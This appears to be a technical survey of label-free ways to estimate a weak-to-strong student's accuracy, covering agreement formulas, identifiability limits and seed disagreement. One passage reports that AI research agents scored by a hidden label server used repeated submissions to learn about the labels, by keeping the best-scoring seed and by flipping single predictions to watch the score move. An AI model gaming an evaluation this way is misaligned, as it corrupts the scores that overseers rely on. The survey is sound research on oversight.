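# Estimating a student model's accuracy without labels, from agreement, consistency and confidence

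## Judging a strong student when no trusted labels exist

In weak-to-strong training, a capable model (the student) learns from labels written by a less capable model or a person (the supervisor). The supervisor's labels are called weak labels, and some of them are wrong. Researchers study this method because they expect to depend on it when models do work that people cannot reliably check. People will then be the weak supervisors. A student may become better than its supervisor, or it may reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. The usual way to find out is to compare its answers with trusted labels, which everyone accepts as correct, but nobody will have trusted labels for work that people cannot reliably check.

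A label-free estimator is a rule for estimating a model's accuracy on a dataset without trusted labels for that dataset. It uses observable signals such as how often models agree, how confident they are, or whether their answers contradict one another.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI set up the experiment that later work builds on. They fine-tuned a small language model, the supervisor, on trusted labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained a second copy of the larger model on trusted labels. Its score, called the "strong ceiling", is a proxy for what the larger model can do when its labels are right.

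Three scores come out of this, and they combine into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the ceiling model 90% and the student 72%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 30 points, and the student closes 12 of them, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.4. A student that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. EleutherAI, a research group that ran its own version of the experiment, points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its errors, has a PGR of 0.

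Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested them on 22 language datasets with two possible answers per question, a set of chess puzzles, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer. Students almost always beat their supervisors. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, while in reward modelling the recovery was usually about a tenth. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the weak labels, raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

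All of these figures depend on trusted labels, both to train the ceiling model and to score everything. Those labels existed because people had already solved the tasks. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that no such labels will exist for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate. They used the labels for scientific purposes and report checking students against them many times while developing their methods, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout. The labels therefore affected the choice of methods as well as the final scores. One of their open questions is whether one can reliably estimate a student's error without any labels.

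A successor experiment at Anthropic used hidden trusted labels to score methods developed by AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the research problem to a team of agents and kept the labels on a remote server, which returned a PGR whenever the agents submitted predictions. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached 0.97, while two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning known methods. Without the server, nobody could have told which of these methods was better. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, and some used the score to get information about the labels. They kept whichever random seed scored best, or flipped a single prediction and checked which way the PGR moved. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not worked on. Another of the top methods gained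 half a point on a production-scale model, which was within the noise; the researchers suspect that they had not drawn a strong enough signal out of the base model.

### Three jobs for an estimator

The replacement for the server depends on what one wants from it. The most ambitious task is to estimate the student's accuracy, for example by stating that it is right 78% of the time. Such an estimate is judged by its absolute error, the difference in percentage points between the estimated and true accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) reports the mean of this error over many datasets.

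Ordering is a less demanding task. A research team usually has many configurations to compare, each a choice of training method, hyperparameters and stopping point, and may only want to rank them by accuracy. Rank correlation measures how well the estimated order matches the true one. It is 1 when the two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Often the team needs only one configuration, so the relevant measure is selection regret, the accuracy lost by choosing the configuration with the highest estimate instead of the most accurate one.

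An estimator can do well at one job and badly at another, as some made-up figures show.

| | True accuracy | Estimator P | Estimator Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 70% | 80% | 72% |
| Configuration B | 74% | 84% | 75% |
| Configuration C | 76% | 86% | 74% |
| Mean absolute error | | 10 points | 1.7 points |
| Rank correlation | | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Selection regret | | 0 points | 2 points |

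Estimator P always identifies the best student to deploy, but it would badly mislead anyone deciding whether that student is good enough. Real benchmarks sometimes behave like P. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) separates benchmarking, which compares models, from evaluation, which states absolute performance. It cites image classifiers that scored noticeably lower on freshly collected images than on the old test sets, though their order hardly changed.

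Claims for label-free methods tend to conflate ranking models with estimating their accuracy. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) proposes using the agreement between a language model that annotates data and a second, student model to measure annotation quality and to choose the annotator. The evidence is a strong correlation between agreement and accuracy. That supports using agreement to rank models, at least among models like the ones tested, but doesn't establish how accurate each one is.

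A student's accuracy often rises early in training and then falls as it fits the supervisor's errors, so the stopping point matters. On the language tasks in Burns et al., stopping at the step with the best accuracy on trusted labels gave a PGR about 10 percentage points higher than stopping at the step that looked best on weak labels. This difference approximates the regret from choosing a checkpoint by the supervisor's labels. The regret can be larger. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, for a simplified neural network with plentiful data, that a student stopped early can outdo its supervisor. In the paper's experiments, performance after that early phase often fell to the supervisor's level or below it.

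### Why every estimator needs an assumption

Suppose the supervisor and the student both answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 80 and disagree on 20. Here are two possibilities for which answers are correct.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Only the student right | 15 | 5 |
| Only the supervisor right | 5 | 15 |
| Supervisor's accuracy | 75% | 75% |
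| Student's accuracy | 85% | 65% |

The two worlds have the same predictions, confidence scores, agreement rates and contradictions, and differ only in their true labels. A label-free estimator must therefore give the same figure in both, and it will be at least 10 points off in one of them. Knowing the supervisor's exact accuracy does not help, since it is 75% in both worlds. With that accuracy and 20 disagreements, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 55% to 95%. The student is the better choice in one world and the supervisor in the other.

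Garg and colleagues prove the general version for a setting with trusted labels for one dataset, the source, and only inputs for another, the target. They assume that the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs are known exactly, so the result doesn't depend on having limited data. Accuracy is identifiable if the observations and assumptions together allow only one value for it. They show that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the assumptions fix the probability of each true label given each target input.

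If the label probabilities are known, we can compute any classifier's accuracy. Now suppose two different sets of label probabilities both fit everything observed. We can build a classifier that, wherever the two sets differ, predicts a label that is less probable under the first set than under the second. Its error is higher under the first set, but we can't tell from the data which set is true, so we can't determine its accuracy. In this sense, estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

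The accuracy estimate depends on which of two standard assumptions is made about how the data has changed. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Under label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Either assumption makes it possible to estimate accuracy by reweighting the labelled source examples, but the weights differ, so the same observations generally give two different estimates. Someone who knows only that one of the two shifts has occurred cannot tell which estimate is correct.

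Collecting more unlabelled data gives a more precise picture of the input distribution, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes in a related problem, but it doesn't help to choose between label mechanisms. Querying the model more doesn't help either. Talwar considers an evaluator who has some labelled points and may query the model on as many further inputs as desired. If the labelled points are consistent with two labelling rules, a model that follows one of them exactly will give the same replies whichever rule is true, even though it is perfect if that rule is true and flawed if the other is.

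The same obstacle applies to easier tasks, such as choosing how to weight two supervisors' labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two worlds with identical unlabelled data in which a student learns from a weighted mixture of these labels. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other. Without trusted labels, any procedure for choosing the weights has an expected squared error at least 0.25 above the best mixture's error of 2 in at least one of the worlds. Equal weights keep the excess to exactly 0.25, so the loss is modest, but no amount of unlabelled data removes it.

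About 400 randomly chosen trusted labels are enough to estimate the student's accuracy to within five points with 95% confidence. In Li and Cai's setting, the regret from choosing weights shrinks in proportion to the number of trusted labels. Label-free estimators are for cases where even a few hundred trusted labels are unavailable.

The theorem of Garg and colleagues concerns classifiers in general, so it does not rule out estimating the accuracy of one particular student. That accuracy is just the share of inputs the student gets right, and an assumption about the student itself can make it possible to estimate this share without determining the correct label for any individual input. Several estimators rely on such an assumption.

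### Six assumptions, and a student that has learned the errors

Six estimators make the following assumptions.

- Agreement rates among several classifiers: the classifiers err independently of one another once the true label is given, and they do better than chance.
- Disagreement between students trained with different random seeds: the students' pooled votes are calibrated, so that a class with 70% of the votes is correct 70% of the time. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, prove that the disagreement rate then equals the error rate on average.
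- Agreement-on-the-line: across many models, accuracy on new data follows accuracy on familiar data along nearly the same straight line as agreement does, the regularity that *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports for neural networks.
- Average thresholded confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues: a confidence cut-off that separates off the right share of answers on labelled data does so on new data too.
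- Logical contradictions: wrong answers clash with other answers at a known rate, so that few errors fit together into a consistent story.
- Departure from the supervisor: the student can express the true answer and is the best fit to the weak labels within a convex class of functions. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that its improvement over the supervisor is then at least as large as its misfit to the weak labels.

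Checking such an assumption usually requires trusted labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object to the calibration condition on this ground, and add that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when the estimate is most needed. The better-than-chance condition matters too, because with two possible answers, reversing every true label leaves all agreement rates unchanged. In a simulation in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), where the judges were worse than chance, the model fitted without labels ranked the items backwards, with an AUC of 0.27 (0.5 is guessing). Adding labels for a tenth of the items raised the AUC to 0.72.

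Weak supervision adds a more specific difficulty, since the student has trained on the errors that the estimator is supposed to detect. In the extreme case, a student reproduces a 75% accurate supervisor exactly. Copies retrained with other seeds never disagree, so the estimate from disagreement is 100%. If the student and the supervisor both sit on a panel of classifiers, every wrong label gets two votes that look independent. A confidence cut-off set using only weak labels measures how well the student predicts its supervisor. The count of contradictions includes those in the supervisor's own answers and misses mistakes that are consistent with each other. Only the student's departure from the supervisor gives the right result here, since a student that never departs cannot be more accurate. This measure is unreliable for students that do depart, because 20 departures may be mostly corrections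 or mostly new mistakes, as in the two worlds above.

Actual students don't imitate their supervisors perfectly. Burns and colleagues expect plain training on unlimited weak labels to produce perfect imitation, but they trained on limited data for a short time. Even so, their plainly trained students' rate of agreement with the supervisor often exceeded the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have shared some of its mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 75 of 100 inputs and the student agrees with it on 80, at least 5 of the shared answers are wrong.

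Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain why a student can learn such errors. A supervisor model is a fixed function of its input, so it gives the same input the same wrong label every time. Much of the theory of noisy labels instead treats mistakes as random, and random mistakes tend to average out. Their example is a supervisor for film-review sentiment that labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only weighs individual words can match every weak label by learning just those two words. A student built on a richer representation of text does better, in their analysis, because mislabelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours, and a student that treats neighbours alike cannot copy the mistake without also getting the neighbours wrong. Under that condition,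 a student's error on the weak labels constrains its error on the true ones, but the condition is another assumption about the true labels.

How much students imitate their supervisors in practice has to be measured. Burns and colleagues were surprised to find that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. They doubt that this will carry over to human supervisors, because their students had no special training in predicting what a small language model would say, whereas a future model trained on a vast amount of human text may predict human mistakes very well.

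## Working out accuracies from agreement rates among several classifiers

Suppose several classifiers answer the same yes-or-no questions and the correct answers are unknown. If the classifiers make mistakes independently, accurate ones agree more often than inaccurate ones, and with three or more classifiers the agreement rates determine each one's accuracy. This method is poorly suited to a student and its supervisor because they tend to make the same mistakes.

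### The three-classifier formula

Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two classifiers, and e₁₂ the share of questions that both get wrong. With only two possible answers, the classifiers agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Both are right on a share 1 − e₁ − e₂ + e₁₂ of the questions, where the last term puts back the shared errors that the subtraction removed twice. Adding the questions that both get wrong gives the agreement rate:

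a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

This holds for any two classifiers, but without labels only a₁₂ is observable. If the errors are independent, then e₁₂ = e₁e₂, and the equation becomes

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

A classifier's margin, m = 1 − 2e, is its accuracy minus its error rate. A perfect classifier has a margin of 1, one that guesses by coin flip has 0, and one that is always wrong has −1. If two classifiers make errors independently, their agreement rate minus their disagreement rate equals the product of their margins.

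Two classifiers give one equation with two unknown margins, which is not enough. A third adds one unknown and two equations, and the margins of classifiers 2 and 3 then cancel:

m₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derived an equivalent formula in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014). For example, three independent classifiers might have error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

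| Pair | Agreement rate a | 2a − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Someone who sees only the agreement rates computes m₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. This makes the first margin 0.8 and the first error rate 0.1. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives the other margins, 0.6 and 0.4, so the other error rates are 0.2 and 0.3.

But 0.64 has a second square root, −0.8, which gives error rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. These are the error rates the classifiers would have if every true label were reversed. Platanios and colleagues exclude this solution by assuming that every classifier does better than chance. It is enough to assume that most of them do, because a single bad classifier can then be identified by its disagreeing with the rest more than half the time. This weaker assumption is usually safe for a student and its supervisor on a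 whole dataset, but it could fail on a set of trick questions that systematically mislead the supervisor.

### Independence within each class

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses how to estimate the reliability of entries in a patient's record when the patient's true condition is unknown. Its model gives each observer separate error rates for each true answer. It assumes conditional independence, which means that among cases with the same true answer, one observer's response carries no information about another's.

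They fitted the model with the EM algorithm. It starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates every observer's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to recompute how probable each answer is, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The algorithm can converge to a local optimum instead of the best overall solution, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

Classifiers can be independent within each class and still violate the condition e₁₂ = e₁e₂ behind the three-classifier formula. Suppose that 10% of cases are positive, and that three classifiers each miss half of the positives and mislabel 2% of the negatives, independently within each class. Each has an error rate of 6.8%. Because errors are concentrated among the positives, any two classifiers are wrong together on 2.5% of all cases, over five times e₁e₂. The formula then estimates each error rate at 4.5% instead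 of 6.8%.

The three-classifier solution of Platanios and colleagues is correct when errors are independent over the whole dataset. Conditionally independent errors also meet this condition if at least two of the three classifiers err equally often on both classes. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) criticises Platanios and colleagues for confusing the two kinds of independence and calls their solution incorrect. Calling it incorrect is too strong, but the criticism matters for the many real tasks that have a rare class that is harder to get right.

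Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, solve the problem under conditional independence and without the EM algorithm. They code the two answers as +1 and −1. The average product of two classifiers' answers is then 2a − 1, the same quantity as before. Subtracting the product of their average answers leaves the covariance, which no longer counts agreement that arises merely because both classifiers favour the commoner class. Under conditional independence,

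covariance₁₂ = (1 − b²)(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)

where b is the share of positives minus the share of negatives, and π is the balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives. This is again a product of one number per classifier, so the same cancellation works. With many classifiers, the covariances form a matrix whose off-diagonal entries all have this product form. One vector fits all the pairs at once, and the name "spectral method" comes from the matrix techniques that find it.

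The class balance b is usually unknown. It can be estimated from the covariances of triples of classifiers, which depend on b differently from the covariances of pairs, or by trying many values of b and keeping the one that makes the observed votes most likely. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the error of the triples method's estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled examples. Estimating b from the true labels would not give a faster rate.

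In their main test on real data, ten classifiers sorted about 19,000 telescope records into gamma rays and background. Weighting the classifiers' votes by the estimated accuracies gave better answers than a majority vote. Each classifier had trained on its own random set of 200 correctly labelled records, so there was far less reason to expect shared mistakes than among students of one supervisor. The test also measured how good the combined vote was, which can improve even when the individual accuracy estimates are fairly inaccurate.

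### The 2014 experiments

Platanios and colleagues measured how accurate their estimates were. Their first dataset came from the Never Ending Language Learning system (NELL), which sorts noun phrases into categories such as fruit, city and disease. Four classifiers judged whether a phrase belonged to a category. One used the adjectives that occur with the phrase on web pages, one its spelling, one the surrounding words and one the accompanying verbs. The dataset had 15 categories with roughly 20,000 labelled phrases each, and the researchers used the labels only to check the estimates.

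The independence formula, applied to three of the four classifiers, missed the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average. That is a considerable error when the rates were often below 10%. Some estimates also fell outside the range from 0 to 50%, where the true values lay. The builders of NELL had tried to make the classifiers' errors independent, but pairs of classifiers erred together roughly nine times as often as independence predicts.

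When errors are rare, the estimated error rate can be off by only a few points even if classifiers share errors nine times as often as independence predicts. Two classifiers that are each wrong 5% of the time would both be wrong on 0.25% of phrases if their errors were independent, and nine times that is 2.25%. For three such classifiers, the formula gives an error rate of 2.8% instead of 5%, which is only about two points too low but misses nearly half of the errors. Some of the excess in NELL may also come from rare classes rather than shared confusions. In the rare-class example above, the classifiers are wrong together over five times as often as independence predicts, even though their errors are independent within each class.

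The researchers then dropped the assumption of independence. N classifiers have 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates, one for each classifier and one for each group of two or more that might err together. The agreement rates give only 2ᴺ − N − 1 equations, so four classifiers have 15 unknowns but 11 equations, and infinitely many solutions fit. The method picks the solution in which the joint error rates are as close as possible to the products of the individual ones, so that it assumes no more dependence than the agreement rates require.

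The method was tested on NELL and on brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of a novel. In the brain-scan task, classifiers identified which of two 40-second passages matched a stretch of brain activity. Each classifier used a different feature of the text, such as word lengths or the characters' emotions.

| Data | Classifiers | Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrases | 3 | Independence formula | 2.8 points |
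| Noun phrases | 4 | Least dependence | 0.5 points |
| Noun phrases, 50 per category | 4 | Least dependence | 0.8 points |
| Brain scans | 4 | Least dependence | 11.0 points |
| Brain scans | 8 | Least dependence | 4.4 points |

The drop from 2.8 to 0.5 points is only partly due to the relaxed assumption, because the better result also used a fourth classifier with a different source of information. The number of classifiers also made a large difference on the brain scans. In all 15 NELL categories, the estimates ranked the classifiers correctly by accuracy. Two alternative methods based on maximum likelihood did much worse in some cases. Their errors were about 30 points on the brain scans with eight classifiers, probably because the optimiser got stuck. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016) replaced the optimisation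 with a Bayesian model and again came within a few percent of the true accuracies on two real datasets.

These are the method's best conditions. The classifiers looked at different features of the input, so they had different reasons to be wrong.

### A student and its supervisor on the same panel

To see what shared errors do to the formula, write the joint error rate as the independent part plus a covariance, e₁₂ = e₁e₂ + cov₁₂. The agreement equation becomes

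2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) + 4cov₁₂

Positive covariance raises agreement, and a formula that assumes independence converts the extra agreement into extra accuracy.

Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 30% of questions, and two students trained on its labels are each wrong on 20%. The two students are both wrong on 14% of questions, and each student is wrong together with the supervisor on 16%. If their errors were independent, these rates would be 4% and 6%. The covariance is therefore 0.10 for each pair, which adds 0.40 to that pair's 2a − 1.

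| Pair | Joint errors | Agreement rate | Product of true margins | Observed 2a − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student and student | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Student and supervisor | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

For either student, the formula gives m² = 0.76 × 0.64 / 0.64 = 0.76, so the margin is 0.87 and the error rate is about 0.06. The supervisor's margin is 0.64 / 0.87 = 0.73, and its error rate is about 0.13. The resulting accuracy estimates look plausible but are too high: 94% for the students, which are actually 80% accurate, and 87% for the supervisor, which is actually 70% accurate.

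The three agreement rates are exactly what we would see if all three models departed independently from some common set of answers, the students on 6% of questions and the supervisor on 13%. We can't tell from the votes whether that common set is the truth. It could equally be the truth with some of the supervisor's misconceptions mixed in, in which case the formula measures how often each model's answers match that mixture.

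The method of least dependence doesn't help with this panel. An independent solution already fits the agreement rates perfectly, so the method returns the same error rates of 6% and 13%. Adding more students of the same supervisor doesn't help either if each new one agrees with the other students 88% of the time and with the supervisor 82% of the time, because the pairwise rates still fit independence. Agreement among larger groups can reveal the problem in some cases, but not when the models differ independently from the same flawed answer key.

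The formula can also rank the students wrongly. Dividing one student's equation by the other's shows that the ratio of their estimated margins is (2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1), where classifier 3 is the supervisor. The student that agrees more often with the supervisor therefore gets the better estimate, even if it is less accurate. Suppose student A is the one above, which is wrong on 20% of questions, including 16% where the supervisor is wrong too. Student B is wrong on 25%, including 22% where the supervisor is wrong too. A agrees with the supervisor 82% of the time and B 89%. If the two students are wrong together on 15% of questions, the formula estimates A's error rate at 12% and B's at 4%, so a team using these estimates would pick B, the less accurate student.

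### Repairs, and what they need

One response is to model the dependence between classifiers' errors. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) describes a competition to detect mutations in DNA, with more than 100 classifiers from laboratories around the world. On the data whose true labels the organisers had disclosed, groups of classifiers made strongly related errors. The paper therefore models the members of each group as noisy versions of a hidden source, an "unobserved teacher", and assumes that the teachers err independently of one another.

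The method finds the groups from predictions alone. If the covariance of every pair is the product of two numbers, one for each classifier, then for any four classifiers covariance₁₂ × covariance₃₄ equals covariance₁₄ × covariance₃₂. Pairs from the same group break this equality, so the method adds up the violations for each pair and clusters classifiers whose pairwise totals are high. Once the groups are known, estimating accuracies reduces to the case of independent classifiers.

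In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor is almost literally a "teacher". Estimating accuracies takes at least three independent teachers, and students of one supervisor have only one. Jaffe and colleagues note that with a single group, the model cannot be distinguished from the ordinary one, in which the hidden source is the truth. Detecting the groups also requires several of them. The guarantee that Jaffe and colleagues give for groups of equal size contains the factor 1 − 3/K, where K is the number of groups, so it is vacuous when K is three or less.

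A team could add more supervisors, but their errors would have to be unrelated. Language models are poor candidates because they share training data, model families and post-training, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out for models that act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that separate or nested groups describe such judges badly, because their dependencies cut across any such grouping. It uses an Ising model to represent the dependence between judges directly. This is more realistic, but each added interaction is another unknown, and the panel of two students and a supervisor already has six unknowns (three error rates and three covariances) with only three pairwise agreement rates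 to estimate them from.

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) gives a method that needs only one model. It assumes that each input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent of one another once the true label is fixed. The model must score each view separately and add up the scores. The three scores then take the place of the three classifiers. Two views are too few for an exact answer, for the same reason that two classifiers are.

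This repair has an advantage for weak supervision, because the proof makes no assumption about how the model was trained. Suppose a student scores three views separately and has learned the supervisor's errors in each. Its three scores are still independent within each class, because the views are. So the method can estimate the student's error rate, provided the student still scores the right answers better on average than the wrong ones.

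Such inputs and such a student are hard to find. A language model processes a text as a whole rather than adding up separate scores for three parts of it. The parts of a text are also related in ways the label doesn't capture. For example, two paragraphs of a film review share an author, a style and a film as well as a verdict. Steinhardt and Liang allow for some of this by requiring the views to be independent only within subclasses of a label, such as different ways of writing the digit 4, but the model's scores must then carry enough information to distinguish the subclasses.

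Corrada-Emmanuel takes a more modest approach and looks for signs that the independence assumption has failed. Three classifiers have eight possible voting patterns. If their errors are independent within each class, the frequencies of these patterns leave exactly two solutions for the accuracies, one the mirror image of the other. If the errors are not independent, solving for the accuracies can give complex numbers or values above 100%, in which case a user can reject that panel of classifiers. In experiments on three datasets, with classifiers trained on separate features, panels that passed these checks sometimes gave estimates within about one percentage point of the true accuracies.

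He also treats an irrational square root in an estimate as a subtler alarm. Accuracies on a finite test are fractions, so such an estimate cannot be exactly right. He criticizes the formula of Platanios and colleagues because it can produce such estimates. The alarm is too sensitive to be much use, because classifiers that are independent in general still show some chance correlation on any particular test. None of his experiments produced a panel with exactly zero correlation.

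A missed alarm matters more here than a false one, and he proves that correlated classifiers can produce sensible estimates, which raise no alarm. The student panel above is an example for the agreement formula, which gave plausible figures of 6% and 13%. If the panel's members depart independently from a shared flawed answer key, the eight voting patterns also fit the independent model and raise no alarm.

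*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) avoids assuming independence by keeping every set of accuracies that is logically consistent with the votes, including those where the classifiers' errors are correlated. For the student panel, the possibilities include a perfect student and one barely better than a coin flip. Narrowing them requires outside information, such as the limited number of trusted labels that *Evaluating multiple models* (2025) combines with unlabelled data and the classifiers' probability scores.

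### Agreement between just two models

A more recent preprint, *Classification Accuracy Estimation Without Labels via Architecture-Agnostic Model Agreement*, claims that two models are enough. It reports that when the models differ in kind and accuracy, their agreement rate approximates the weaker model's accuracy. The full estimator also compares the models' probabilities and corrects for class imbalance and calibration bias. On standard image and text benchmarks, its estimates were often within 1–2% of the weaker model's true accuracy.

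The agreement equation shows when the basic claim holds. Write w for the weaker model and s for the stronger:

agreement = (1 − e_w) + (2e_sw − e_s)

The first bracket is the weaker model's accuracy. The second is zero when the weaker model shares half of the stronger model's errors, and small whenever the stronger model makes few errors. If the models are independent, the weaker one usually shares less than half of the stronger one's errors, so the two agree less often than the weaker one is right. In the first example of this section, the classifiers with error rates of 0.1 and 0.3 agree 66% of the time, and the weaker one is right 70% of the time. The preprint's result therefore suggests either that its stronger models were rarely wrong or that they shared many of their errors with the weaker ones.

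A student trained on its supervisor's labels may share well over half of its errors with the supervisor. In the worked example it shares 16 of its 20 points of error, and agreement is 82%, higher than the supervisor's accuracy of 70%, as it was for many of the students that Burns and colleagues trained. If the preprint's rule held for such pairs, the same supervisor would also have two accuracies, 82% based on its agreement with student A and 89% based on its agreement with student B, although its labels are the same. Even a correct figure for the supervisor would not show how much better the student is.

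The equation is more useful to someone who knows the supervisor's accuracy. If the student and supervisor agree on 82% of questions and the supervisor is 70% accurate, they must both be wrong on at least 12% of questions. This rules out the 6% error rate that the three-classifier formula gave for the student.

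## Disagreement between students trained with different random seeds

A team with only one student can make another by repeating the training with a different random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Both students then answer the same unlabelled questions, and the share on which they differ estimates their error rate. This estimate is often surprisingly good for image classifiers trained on correct labels. But students trained on the same weak labels also learn many of the same mistakes, and because they agree on those, the estimate can be too low.

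### Two runs that disagree as often as they err

In 2020 Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported that two networks trained on separate datasets disagree on new inputs about as often as each of them is wrong. A year later Jiang and colleagues found that roughly the same holds when both networks train on the same data. The two rates need not match. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of inputs could disagree on none, if they make identical mistakes, or on 20%, if they are never wrong on the same input. One would expect networks trained on the same data to be near the lower end.

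Most of the experiments used ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, and three collections of small images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain pictures from 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. The researchers varied the network's width, the learning rate, the batch size and other settings, and trained two copies with each combination. The copies differed in their initial weights, in the order of the examples, in the training data, or in both data and initial weights. These are the averages over 100 networks, each trained on 10,000 examples:

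| What differs between copies | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Data | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Order of examples | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

Across settings, copies trained on the same data typically had an error rate between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement rate, so estimating error from disagreement was either about right or too optimistic. For copies trained on separate data, the error rate was between 0.9 and 1 times the disagreement rate.

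Disagreement also ranked the settings well. Jiang and colleagues report R², which measures how closely error follows a straight line in disagreement, and Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of settings are in the right order. Both were generally above 0.85, partly because networks trained with data augmentation (random changes to the training images) differed greatly from those trained without it. Within either group, R² was as low as about 0.7 and tau about 0.6, which means that disagreement ordered about 80% of pairs correctly. A team choosing between similar configurations should expect figures closer to these lower ones.

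One pair of copies is enough for a rough ranking, but more pairs improve the estimate of the error rate. In one test on CIFAR-10, the average gap between error and disagreement was 11% of their size with one pair and 3% with four.

### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. If we trained a very large number of copies, we could group yes-or-no questions by the share of copies that answer yes. The pooled votes are calibrated if, in the group where this share is q, yes is the right answer to a share q of the questions.

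Two randomly chosen copies disagree when the first outputs yes and the second outputs no, or the reverse. The probability of this is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, or 2q(1 − q).

A randomly chosen copy is wrong when the right answer is yes and it outputs no, or when the right answer is no and it outputs yes. By calibration, the right answer is yes with probability q, so the error rate is again q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q.

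Within a group, another copy's answers have the same mix of yes and no as the true answers, so a copy disagrees with another copy as often as it disagrees with the truth. If 90% of the copies say yes, for example, both rates are 18%. Because the two rates are equal in every group, they are also equal over the whole dataset.

The equality concerns averages, so the copies may still all agree on a wrong answer to an individual question. Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to more than two answers and show that the gap between the two rates cannot exceed a particular measure of calibration error. This bound is loose. For CIFAR-10 copies with different initial weights, the calibration error was 0.098 and the gap was 0.030. The equality can also hold without calibration, because deviations in different groups can cancel out.

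The agreement equation for yes-or-no questions gives another way to see what the estimator needs. For two copies with the same error rate e, a disagreement rate d and a share s of questions that both get wrong, it becomes

e = d/2 + s

The disagreement rate equals the error rate exactly when the students share half of their errors. If they share more, the disagreement rate underestimates the error rate.

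### Checking the condition

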